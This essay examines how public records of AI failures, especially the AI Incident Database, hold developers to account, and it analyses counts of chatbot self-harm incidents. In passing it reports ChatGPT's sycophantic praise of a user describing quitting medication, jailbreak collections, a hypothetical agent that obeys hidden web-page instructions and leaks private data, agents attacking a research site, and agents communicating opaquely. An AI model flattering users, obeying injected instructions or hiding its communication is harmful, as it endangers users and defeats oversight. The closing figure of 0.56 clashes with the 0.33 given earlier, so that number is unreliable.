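# User-Compiled Records of AI Failures as an Accountability Mechanism

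## What user-compiled records are and how they might hold developers to account

People without privileged access to AI systems keep public records of how those systems fail. These user-compiled records range from databases with editors and written rules to loose collections of screenshots on social media. The compilers include lawyers, academics and engineers as well as ordinary customers. Many hope that a public record will put pressure on companies to explain their failures and fix them, although the companies mostly have no duty to reply.

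In April 2025 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, publicised a fault that the company's own tests had missed. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, over 24 and 25 April. Users then posted screenshots on X and Reddit of ChatGPT praising almost anything they told it. VentureBeat (2025) reproduced one in which a user critical of AI pretended to have stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. On 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the next day the company began to withdraw the latest one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledges that the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users.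 Some of its expert testers had found the model slightly off, but the people in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

### Incidents, hazards and responses

An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly caused it. A hazard is a potential for harm that has not yet led to an incident. By these definitions, many of the April screenshots documented hazards. For example, a chatbot that applauds an invented patient for giving up medication has hurt nobody, but it would be an incident if a real patient gave up medication on the chatbot's encouragement and fell ill.

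The definition of an incident follows the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reports about harm from AI. The word "allegedly" matters in this definition because, as *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains, the database records public allegations and does not rule on whether each one is true.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. Suppose a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. Atherton and McGregor would count that as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classes near misses as hazards and reserves "incident" for actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in databases and laws. The European Union's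 AI Act, for example, excludes near misses from its "serious incidents". Two honest compilers can therefore publish different totals for the same year. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult.

A report is one article, post or document about an incident. One incident may have dozens of reports, so a count of reports measures press attention as much as harm.

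The provider (called the "developer" in the AIID) is the organisation that makes an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. If an airline runs a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, the airline is the deployer, and each firm can blame the other after a failure.

A response is a public acknowledgement of an incident by either of them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has used the word in two ways. Its *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* describes an official statement by the organisation allegedly responsible, ideally covering what happened, why, and what it will do about it. Atherton and McGregor's newer guide counts any concrete action someone takes because of the incident, including a regulator's inquiry or a lawsuit. The older, narrower sense is the useful one for accountability, because someone else's lawsuit does not show that the company has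 answered anybody.

### Four kinds of record

Incident databases gather reports of harm, largely from the press, and group them by event. The AIAAIC Repository, a British-run collection of AI incidents and controversies, dates from 2019, and the AIID opened to the public in late 2020. According to the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which announced the AIID, the database's founders modeled it on aviation and computer security and started partly from informal lists that individual researchers had been keeping.

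The next records to appear were collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its provider has trained it to refuse. Users began sharing them within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, first on forums and then on dedicated websites and in code repositories.

Comparison sites let a user ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. The best known, Chatbot Arena, opened in spring 2023. The votes record which model people prefer, and a model can lose a vote without having done anything harmful.

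Users' own logs and transcripts are the least organised kind of user-compiled record. People have posted screenshots of misbehaving chatbots since at least 2016, when Microsoft's Tay produced racist output. Logs detailed enough for statistics came later, with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code (2025). These programs write and run software on a user's instructions and save a file of each session on the user's machine.

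These kinds of record are useful for different things. A database entry can establish that someone alleged a harm, but it usually contains little about the mechanism. Anyone can test whether a jailbreak works, but it may not have hurt anyone. Votes can make a model worse if the developer trains on them. In its account of the April fault, OpenAI said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Users' private ratings had therefore probably helped to produce the behaviour that users then complained about in public.

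### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountable" often means little more than "open".

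Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but researchers have since applied the definition to software. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside algorithm developers and their regulators, with courts often settling disputes over harm. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds standards for the forum to judge by and says that accountability exists only when every element is in place.

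A public record supplies one part of this relation, the information. In Bovens's scheme, the actor informs the forum about its own conduct. A user-compiled record is valuable because it reveals failures that the company has not disclosed or, as in April 2025, has not understood. But Bovens is explicit that transparency is only a precondition of accountability, since information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it.

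The record gives its compilers no power to compel an answer. The AIID invites companies to submit responses and presents this as an opportunity for them, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official responses in the database. The compilers also cannot punish anyone, and for Bovens the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information".

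His definition still allows two ways around the problem. Consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and they may come from somebody other than the forum that exposed the failure. Ombudsmen and audit offices in many countries can reveal mismanagement but cannot enforce a remedy, so they rely on parliament to apply pressure. A user-compiled record could work in the same way if a court, a regulator or a large customer acts on it.

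OpenAI's statement of 2 May 2025 looks more like a voluntary explanation under pressure than accountability by Bovens's standard. OpenAI gave dates and probable causes, called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to make sycophancy tests part of the launch process, and much of this is what a forum would want to hear. The company may well have felt obliged to explain itself to its customers, and Bovens allows for informal obligations. But OpenAI decided what to disclose, and the people who had posted the screenshots had no right to ask further questions or to check that the new tests existed.

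### Why outsiders lack formal access

People who compile public records of AI failures generally lack formal access, which is access to a system, its logs or its makers under a contract, programme or law. Testing firms that providers hire before a launch have formal access, as do regulators with the power to demand documents.

One reason is that most leading models are closed. They run on the provider's computers, and users see the answers but not the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its training data or the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt. Users may not even know which model answered. In August 2026 a subscriber wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, that the company had acknowledged a fault that sent about 3% of turns in its Pro and Thinking modes to a smaller model. If that account is right, some customers were judging the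 larger model by the smaller one's answers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove part of this obstacle, but the download doesn't include other people's conversations.

Terms of service are another barrier, because providers commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and people who test them risk losing their accounts. Some researchers have asked for safe harbours, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

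The logs may matter most, because a user has only a few conversations and the provider has all of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It later traced most of the mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The cause was a training reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Outsiders could notice the word, but they needed the logs to measure how common it was across ChatGPT and the training data to explain why.

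Providers also miss some failures. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem (quoted in Willison 2025) that its evaluations failed to capture the problems users were reporting, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. This suggests that automated monitoring misses many failures, but it doesn't measure how many the public reports, because those people may include the companies' own staff.

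### How to judge a record

Four questions help in judging any record of this kind:

1. Who compiled it, and with what access?
2. How does anyone check the entries?
3. Which failures are missing?
4. What changed afterwards, and how much credit can the record take?

People who compile these records differ in skill and motive as well as access. Among those who raised the alarm in April 2025, VentureBeat names Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Neither was a typical customer, and Delangue's firm offers an alternative to closed products like ChatGPT. Readers should know this background when weighing the two men's complaints, although it doesn't make the complaints wrong.

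Checking these records is hard because a screenshot can leave out earlier turns of the conversation or a standing instruction on how the chatbot should behave. Repeating the prompt is a limited check because chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next. Once a provider withdraws a version of a closed model, outsiders can no longer test it.

User-compiled records include only failures that people notice and choose to share. This creates selection bias, because some failures are more likely to be recorded than others. Absurd flattery is easy to notice and share in a screenshot, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved. Most records also lack any measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity for harm there was, such as the total number of conversations. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a hundred bad transcripts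 came from ten thousand conversations or ten billion.

It is easy to claim that user records led a developer to make a change, but hard to show it. At a minimum, the record has to come before the change. The April posts meet this test, since Fortune (2025) describes users flooding social media with examples in the week before the rollback. But eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* describes complaints on Reddit about the chatbot's eagerness to please and links them to an earlier update, of 27 March. If users were already complaining then, OpenAI let the problem continue for weeks, and complaints alone were not enough to make it act.

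The developer's own statement is better evidence. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the growing frequency and persistence of users' reports prompted the investigation that found the three bugs. OpenAI's account of April is less specific. It says the company spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which could mean public posts, the thumbs-down button, or both. If users complained privately, their complaints may have led to a fix without any public record playing a part. Companies also have an interest in telling these stories in ways that make them look responsive to customers or already in control of the problem.

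A developer's response may also have other causes. Staff may have found the fault themselves, or a lawsuit or scheduled release may explain the timing. In the goblin case, users' complaints about overfamiliarity prompted the first inquiry, but a safety researcher at OpenAI asked for goblins and gremlins to be included in the check.

The most demanding test is to compare these failures with similar ones that nobody outside the company recorded. If companies fix the unrecorded failures just as quickly, the public record has added little. OpenAI's goblins are close to an unrecorded case. Employees noticed them as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. But users had already remarked on the goblins in the previous model, so OpenAI may not have acted unprompted. A reliable comparison would need a list of the faults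 that a company found and fixed without any prompting, which outsiders cannot compile.

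## The AI Incident Database: how a public submission becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database began in late 2018 as a spreadsheet in which Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, collected cases of AI causing harm. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk for the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) recalled settling on the word "incidents" after ruling out the alternatives. He rejected "accidents" and "failures" because they exclude intended harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they did not sound like events, and "crashes" because it was too specific.

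McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database (AIID) partly on aviation's shared archive of past accidents. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* credits that archive with much of the safety of air travel, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each listed software flaw a standard number, so that engineers at different companies know they mean the same flaw. Each AIID incident likewise has a permanent number.

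Unlike aviation databases, the AIID has no legal powers behind it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) points out that aircraft operators in the United States must report every accident. Reporting to the AIID is voluntary, and its editors work from public documents.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, helped McGregor build the public version, which opened in November 2020. A dedicated organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over. Two years after opening, the database held just over 300 incidents and 2,000 reports. By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, and in mid-November the newest entry on its home page was Incident 1828. Editors retire a number when they merge duplicates, so the number of incidents is probably a little lower than 1,828.

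### Who fills it and who pays

Anyone can submit a report, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) thanks 96 submitters by name. But in mid-2026 the leaderboard on the database's *About* page credited Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports, which was more than half of the incidents and roughly half of the reports. Anonymous contributors together came second, with 156 incidents and 934 reports, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, came third.

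Atherton has a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University. McGregor is the only other incident editor listed. With so few editors, one person's curiosity can affect which incidents the database records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to read the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place, but the search did preserve events that the foreign press had mostly ignored.

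The database's funding is tight. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including software engineers. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports over 400,000 active users in 2025 and a jump in hosting costs that December, when traffic outgrew the servers' free capacity. In November, visitors had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that charitable foundations are suited to paying for maintenance and is looking instead to firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. One of these firms, Trustible, is leading a one-year trial that offers sponsors early access to the data and direct input into the database's development.

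These sponsors have a commercial interest in making AI failures visible. McGregor is open about this and pitches the database to them as a place to find customers who have just learned they have a problem. This doesn't show that sponsors influence which incidents get in, but they may have a say in how the database develops.

### From web form to entry

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. The case became Incident 1558, which Atherton and McGregor use repeatedly as an example in their editorial guide.

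A submitter can paste in a link or complete a full form. Editors process full forms first, according to the AI Incident Database. The submitter uses the full form to enter the source's web address, title, authors, dates and complete text, and to suggest whether it documents an incident or only a potential one. If the incident is already in the database, the submitter adds its number. An editor then compares the text with the original and removes advertisements and menus, but must not change the wording.

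Next comes the test for an incident, which has five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Third, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The bankruptcy motion passes this test because the firm filed it, and a court and the other parties had to deal with the errors. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, there would have been no incident. A chatbot outage is not an incident either, even if thousands of people report it, unless it does further damage, such as interrupting emergency care. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually fails the fourth question, since its safeguard worked.

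A single source can be enough for an entry. Editors prefer court filings, regulators' notices and companies' own disclosures, followed by independent reporting with clear sourcing. They rank first-hand social media posts near the bottom, but use one when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. They try to avoid screenshots whose origin nobody can trace. This keeps out some fabrications but puts ordinary users at a disadvantage. Many of the ChatGPT screenshots of April 2025 would have been hard to get into the database without press coverage, even apart from the question of whether they showed harm.

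Before creating a new incident, the editor searches the existing ones. The editor adds a second article about the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, or an article about a later sanction, to the same incident as an additional report. The editor does the same with an article about a regulator's inquiry that opens months after a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" where the facts are still allegations. The editor uses the date of the event if anyone can establish it, so the bankruptcy case is dated 9 April, the day of the filing, rather than the date of the later news stories. The title contained "Reportedly" in August, but Atherton and McGregor's model title in October omits it, as their rules allow once an institution has admitted an event or a court has made a finding.

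Editors add the tags last, in four fields: the alleged developer (the provider), the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. They pair each specific name with a general class so that researchers can find similar cases. Under these rules, editors list Sullivan & Cromwell as the alleged deployer, along with the class "law firms", and the harmed parties can include the court and the parties to the case. For a private victim, editors may give only a class, such as "elderly scam victims".

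The provider's name is the one most easily left out of an entry. Editors are not allowed to guess it from a law firm's client list or a product's popularity, so if no source names the tool, they don't name the company. This rule is fair to companies uninvolved in a failure, but it also lets a deployer keep its supplier out of the record by not saying which product it used.

### Cases that strain the rules

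Paeth and colleagues, who had all worked on the database or on ways of classifying its contents, looked through more than 750 incidents for ones that didn't fit the rules well.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which eventually led the government to resign, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. The harm has no obvious end, because many children went into foster care and families faced severe financial burdens. The AIID lists the scandal as a single incident, number 101, although an editor could reasonably have treated each family's case as a separate one.

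The same problem of units affects much smaller cases, because each entry adds one to the total however many people it involves. One entry from autumn 2026 covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Another, from earlier that year, covers one woman in Ontario who reportedly lost $14,000 to a fake video of a YouTube star.

A translation program may produce the same sexist translation for thousands of users, and two editors could never write an entry for each case. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues proposed the "variant", an incident involving the same system, the same causes and similar harm as one already in the database. A variant takes the original's number with a suffix, so the editor doesn't have to write a full new entry. If a facial-recognition system at a checkpoint keeps misidentifying people, the first known case is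 the incident and the later ones are variants.

Editors can still open a new incident when filing a report as a variant would hide different actors, places or consequences. The summer 2026 batch includes at least six separate incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis. One vehicle went onto light-rail tracks, another drove into floodwater and a third obstructed an ambulance, so separate entries make sense. But a fourth entry covers several robotaxis that entered closed freeway construction zones in two states, so the number of Waymo entries is not the number of times its cars have failed.

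The AIID uses the term "issues" for what the OECD calls hazards. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category because reports of potential harm were accumulating in the review queue. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but none described a known misidentification. One could argue that the surveillance itself violates people's rights, or that human guards would violate them even without the software, in which case the AI has not caused the harm. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without settling this argument. The distinction between issues and incidents follows cybersecurity practice, where people are warned about a software flaw even if no one has exploited it yet.

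Harm to a whole society is harder still, because there may be no identifiable victim. In Incident 348, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues explain that the editors take the broader view and index such cases. The October 2026 guide is stricter and treats a study that finds a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an issue until someone can name the events. This rule makes the incidents more concrete but leaves some very widespread harms out of the incident count.

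### Labels by people and by machine

Two groups have labelled parts of the database by hand, giving researchers more than the editors' tags for comparing incidents. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes, each marked as known or potential. It is of little use for deepfakes, which often do damage while the software works as intended.

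Hand labelling is slow. At the time of Paeth and colleagues' review, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from CSET's taxonomy and 188 had labels from the other taxonomy. CSET's annotators still disagreed with one another after the definitions had been clarified several times.

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses language models to label the entire database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well this works. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad domain of risk and narrower subdomain. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Eight models did the same task, and MIT compared their answers with the consensus.

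The two human reviewers did not agree very well with each other. MIT measured their agreement on severity and risk level using quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity, conventionally considered "fair", and 0.56 on risk level, considered "moderate".

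Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, did best overall. Both matched or exceeded the agreement among reviewers on severity, cause and domain. The models did poorly on EU risk level, where four of the eight, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored below zero. MIT then had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every scheme.

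That result is weaker than it sounds, because MIT tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to develop them. It plans to hold back a fresh set for later checks. With ten incidents, one changed answer moves the score for domain or subdomain by ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT scored them against the consensus but scored the reviewers against each other before they had talked. The consensus probably has fewer individual quirks, which would make it easier to agree with. The two reviewers often disagreed on severity, so a model that matches the human level there has met a low standard.

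Charts of severity or legal risk therefore deserve more suspicion than charts of cause. Every model scored well above the human level on cause, which gives some support to the finding on MIT's chart page that people intentionally caused roughly half of the incidents. The same page puts 5% of incidents in the AI Act's "unacceptable" tier, the one the law prohibits. If a model wrongly moved one in twenty of the other incidents into that tier, about half of the incidents there would not belong. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative and to check them by further analysis.

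### Why the counts differ

AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Like the AIID, it relies on people to choose and edit its entries. Its name suggests a wider scope, since a controversy need not involve harm and automation need not involve AI. Editors of the two collections can therefore treat an event differently even when they have read the same article.

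The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is largely automated. The OECD takes news from Event Registry, a service that collects articles, and software groups the articles that cover the same event. AI then generates an explanation of why an event qualifies. For one item about malicious code aimed at industrial control systems, the explanation on the OECD's page listed the category of harm as damage to critical infrastructure and described the event as an incident, not just a potential risk.

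The OECD monitor's total is nearly ten times the AIID's. In September 2026 the OECD gave the total as about 17,629 incidents and hazards at one point and about 17,048 at another. The totals may differ because the software regroups or reclassifies older items.

Much of the gap between the monitor and the AIID comes from their different inclusion rules. The monitor's items that month included a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, and AI agents that had developed opaque ways of communicating in simulated environments. Neither would count as an incident under the AIID's rules, because the first is a general concern and the second is a hazard. An August item was about ClarityCheck, a face-search service that left more than nine million facial images in an unsecured database. The AIID's editors would probably reject it too, because although the service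 used AI, the leak came from an ordinary security mistake.

The rest of the gap comes from how the items are collected. Software can go through far more news, from more places, than two editors can, and it keeps recording deepfake scams however repetitive they become. But it misses any event its news service misses, and a grouping error can make it count one event as two. The AIID's editors also accept documents that are not news. Recent entries rest on a Japanese city's notice about a bus that hit a stone wall and a Slovenian medical chamber's warning about a faked video of a surgeon.

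### What an entry leaves out

AIID entries often give engineers little information they can use to prevent further failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes this criticism of existing incident databases in general. Suppose an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. To find out why, an investigator would want the agent's activity log, including its written reasoning, along with documentation of the system and details of the tools it could use. A news story would seldom establish whether the fault lay in the training, the web page or the agent's misreading of its task, and each calls for a different remedy.

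Even expert victims may not be able to identify the model or developer involved. Incident 1828 concerns Epoch AI, a research organisation whose website AI agents attacked during a safety-testing firm's evaluation in October 2026. Epoch published its own incident report but did not name the model or developer because it had not independently verified which were involved.

Companies could supply the causes of incidents, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes their silence to liability law. A person who sues over a defective product has to show harm, and a company's written account of harm could help them do so. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with some two thousand similar lawsuits waiting. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering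 requirements without adding to their legal risk. This may well make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. McGregor concedes that the network of shared databases the AIID's founders hoped for has not materialised.

A legal duty to report would help only partly. Paeth and colleagues point out that a company's logs may be inadequate, corrupted or deliberately destroyed, and that customers can alter a system in ways its maker never sees. Logs also can't fully establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI, because that depends on events that did not occur.

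The entries can be defended as they stand because they help answer a different question from the engineer's. They name who was allegedly harmed, who ran the system and who responded. *From Incidents to Insights* used 962 incidents and 4,743 reports to look for patterns in who takes responsibility. It found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and what they did, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how severe the harm was, and activity logs would not have revealed this pattern.

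The editors can also examine the quality of an answer. The AI Incident Database gives the example of Facebook's statement about The BL, an operation that used the company's services to manipulate people. Facebook described what had happened and listed what it had removed, including 610 accounts and 156 groups. The AIID accepts this as a response but notes that Facebook gave no details of how it would prevent this from happening again.

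## Chatbots and self-harm: what incident counts can show

The number of AIID entries about chatbots mishandling talk of suicide or self-harm rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them, and families and journalists may have become more likely to notice and report this kind of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, co-wrote the paper.

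### How a harm reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues picture the route from a harm to a database entry as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: somebody can notice the harm.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
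6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A teenager's suicide passes the first filter, but the chatbot's part in it may not pass the second, because the parents may never see the conversations on their child's phone. If they do, they may not want a reporter to read them.

Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to be recorded, especially when they obviously involve AI and the victim speaks English, has money and is willing to talk. The paper's example is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a statement from the company. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court are moderately likely to be recorded, and slow, private or widely spread harms are the least likely. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes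 about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem. A comparable chatbot case might be a man in Brazil who sleeps less and sees fewer friends each month because he is up all night talking to a companion app.

The effects of the filters compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow one has a 50% chance. The chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, for the sudden harm and 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, for the slow one. The sudden harm is therefore about 34 times as likely to enter the database, although it is only 1.8 times as likely to pass any one filter. If 100 sudden harms and 1,000 slow ones occurred in a year, the database would gain about 53 entries for sudden harms and 16 for slow ones, and a reader might wrongly conclude that sudden harms were more common. In reality the filters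 are not independent, since a lawsuit, for example, can get a harm past several of them at once.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. For chatbots and suicide, the bias probably changed. Once the first lawsuits were in the news, a bereaved parent had a reason to look through a child's chat history, and an editor had a reason to run the story. In the invented example, raising the slow harm's chance at each filter from 50% to 60% would triple the number of entries even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

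### From two entries to twelve

The paper's test case is the number of conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. Each such conversation counts, whether or not it ended in injury.

A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many harmful cases each one covered. The two entries from 2024 each described one person's suicide, giving a harm count of two. The twelve entries from 2025 gave a count between 10,014 and 110,025.

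Only six of those twelve were about individuals, and another three were about safety tests in which people deliberately elicited bad answers from chatbots. The remaining three were composites, entries that each cover many cases. One came from a warning by the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. The other two account for nearly all of the jump. One of these came from a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other from an assessment of chatbot personas that people had apparently designed to promote various harms.

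One of these composites counts chatbots and the other counts users in crisis, so neither counts harmful conversations. The one about personas appears to be the AI Incident Database's Incident 975, an allegation that people created at least 10,000 chatbots promoting eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. An unknown share of these chatbots had nothing to do with self-harm. The OpenAI statement seems to be the basis of Incident 1253, for which the database lists four reports. A count of users in crisis measures exposure rather than harm, because someone can confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and get a good answer. The figure of 10,014 is therefore not a hard lower bound on harm, which is how the paper treats database counts.

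The number of AIID cases involving individuals rose from two in the first year to six in the second. These numbers are too small to show much. If each of the eight cases had been equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

The OECD's largely automated monitor exaggerated the trend in a different way. It had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. One composite, *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), combines multiple lawsuits and reports about both ChatGPT and Character.AI. Many of the duplicates probably arise because the monitor processes news in four-day windows. A lawsuit over a suicide may stay in the news for months, and an article that appears a week after the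 first reports can become a new incident.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues drew on usage data to estimate how many harmful conversations actually took place. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. The researchers used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up the US figures to include other chatbots, which gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

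OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to every chatbot gave an exposure of about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm, the researchers used OpenAI's published tests of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide. They inferred that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. On these assumptions, there were about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

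| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID, assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000- to 55,000-fold |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10-fold |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
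| Estimated exposure | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

Harm per exposure fell by about 44%, from 0.60 (2.4/4) in 2024 to 0.33 (4/12) in 2025. The paper prints the ratio between the two years upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, which would mean a rise. Chatbots had apparently become safer per conversation, even though the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million.

The paper calls this combination "mitigating". To test the verdict, the researchers ran a simulation that allowed for errors of roughly a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate. It gave a 58.6% probability to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", which would mean that harm per conversation was rising while exposure rose or held steady. The error factors are themselves rough guesses, so these percentages are approximate and suggest only that the verdict is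 somewhat more likely to be right than not.

Its main weakness is that it extends OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. Most of the high-profile suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to character platforms, which tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Character.AI had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, and OpenAI's data doesn't cover how Character.AI's characters responded to a suicidal 14-year-old. This weakness also grew over the period, because ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60%. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot.

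Even for ChatGPT, the fall to 0.56 is OpenAI's own report of its improvement in another form. The researchers calculated harmful conversations by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rate of undesired answers, so dividing by exposure gives that same rate back, averaged over the year. User numbers affect the result only by giving busy months more weight. OpenAI measured the rate on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. It published no figures for models before GPT-4o, and the paper notes that models can get worse over long conversations, where many of the alleged harms occurred.

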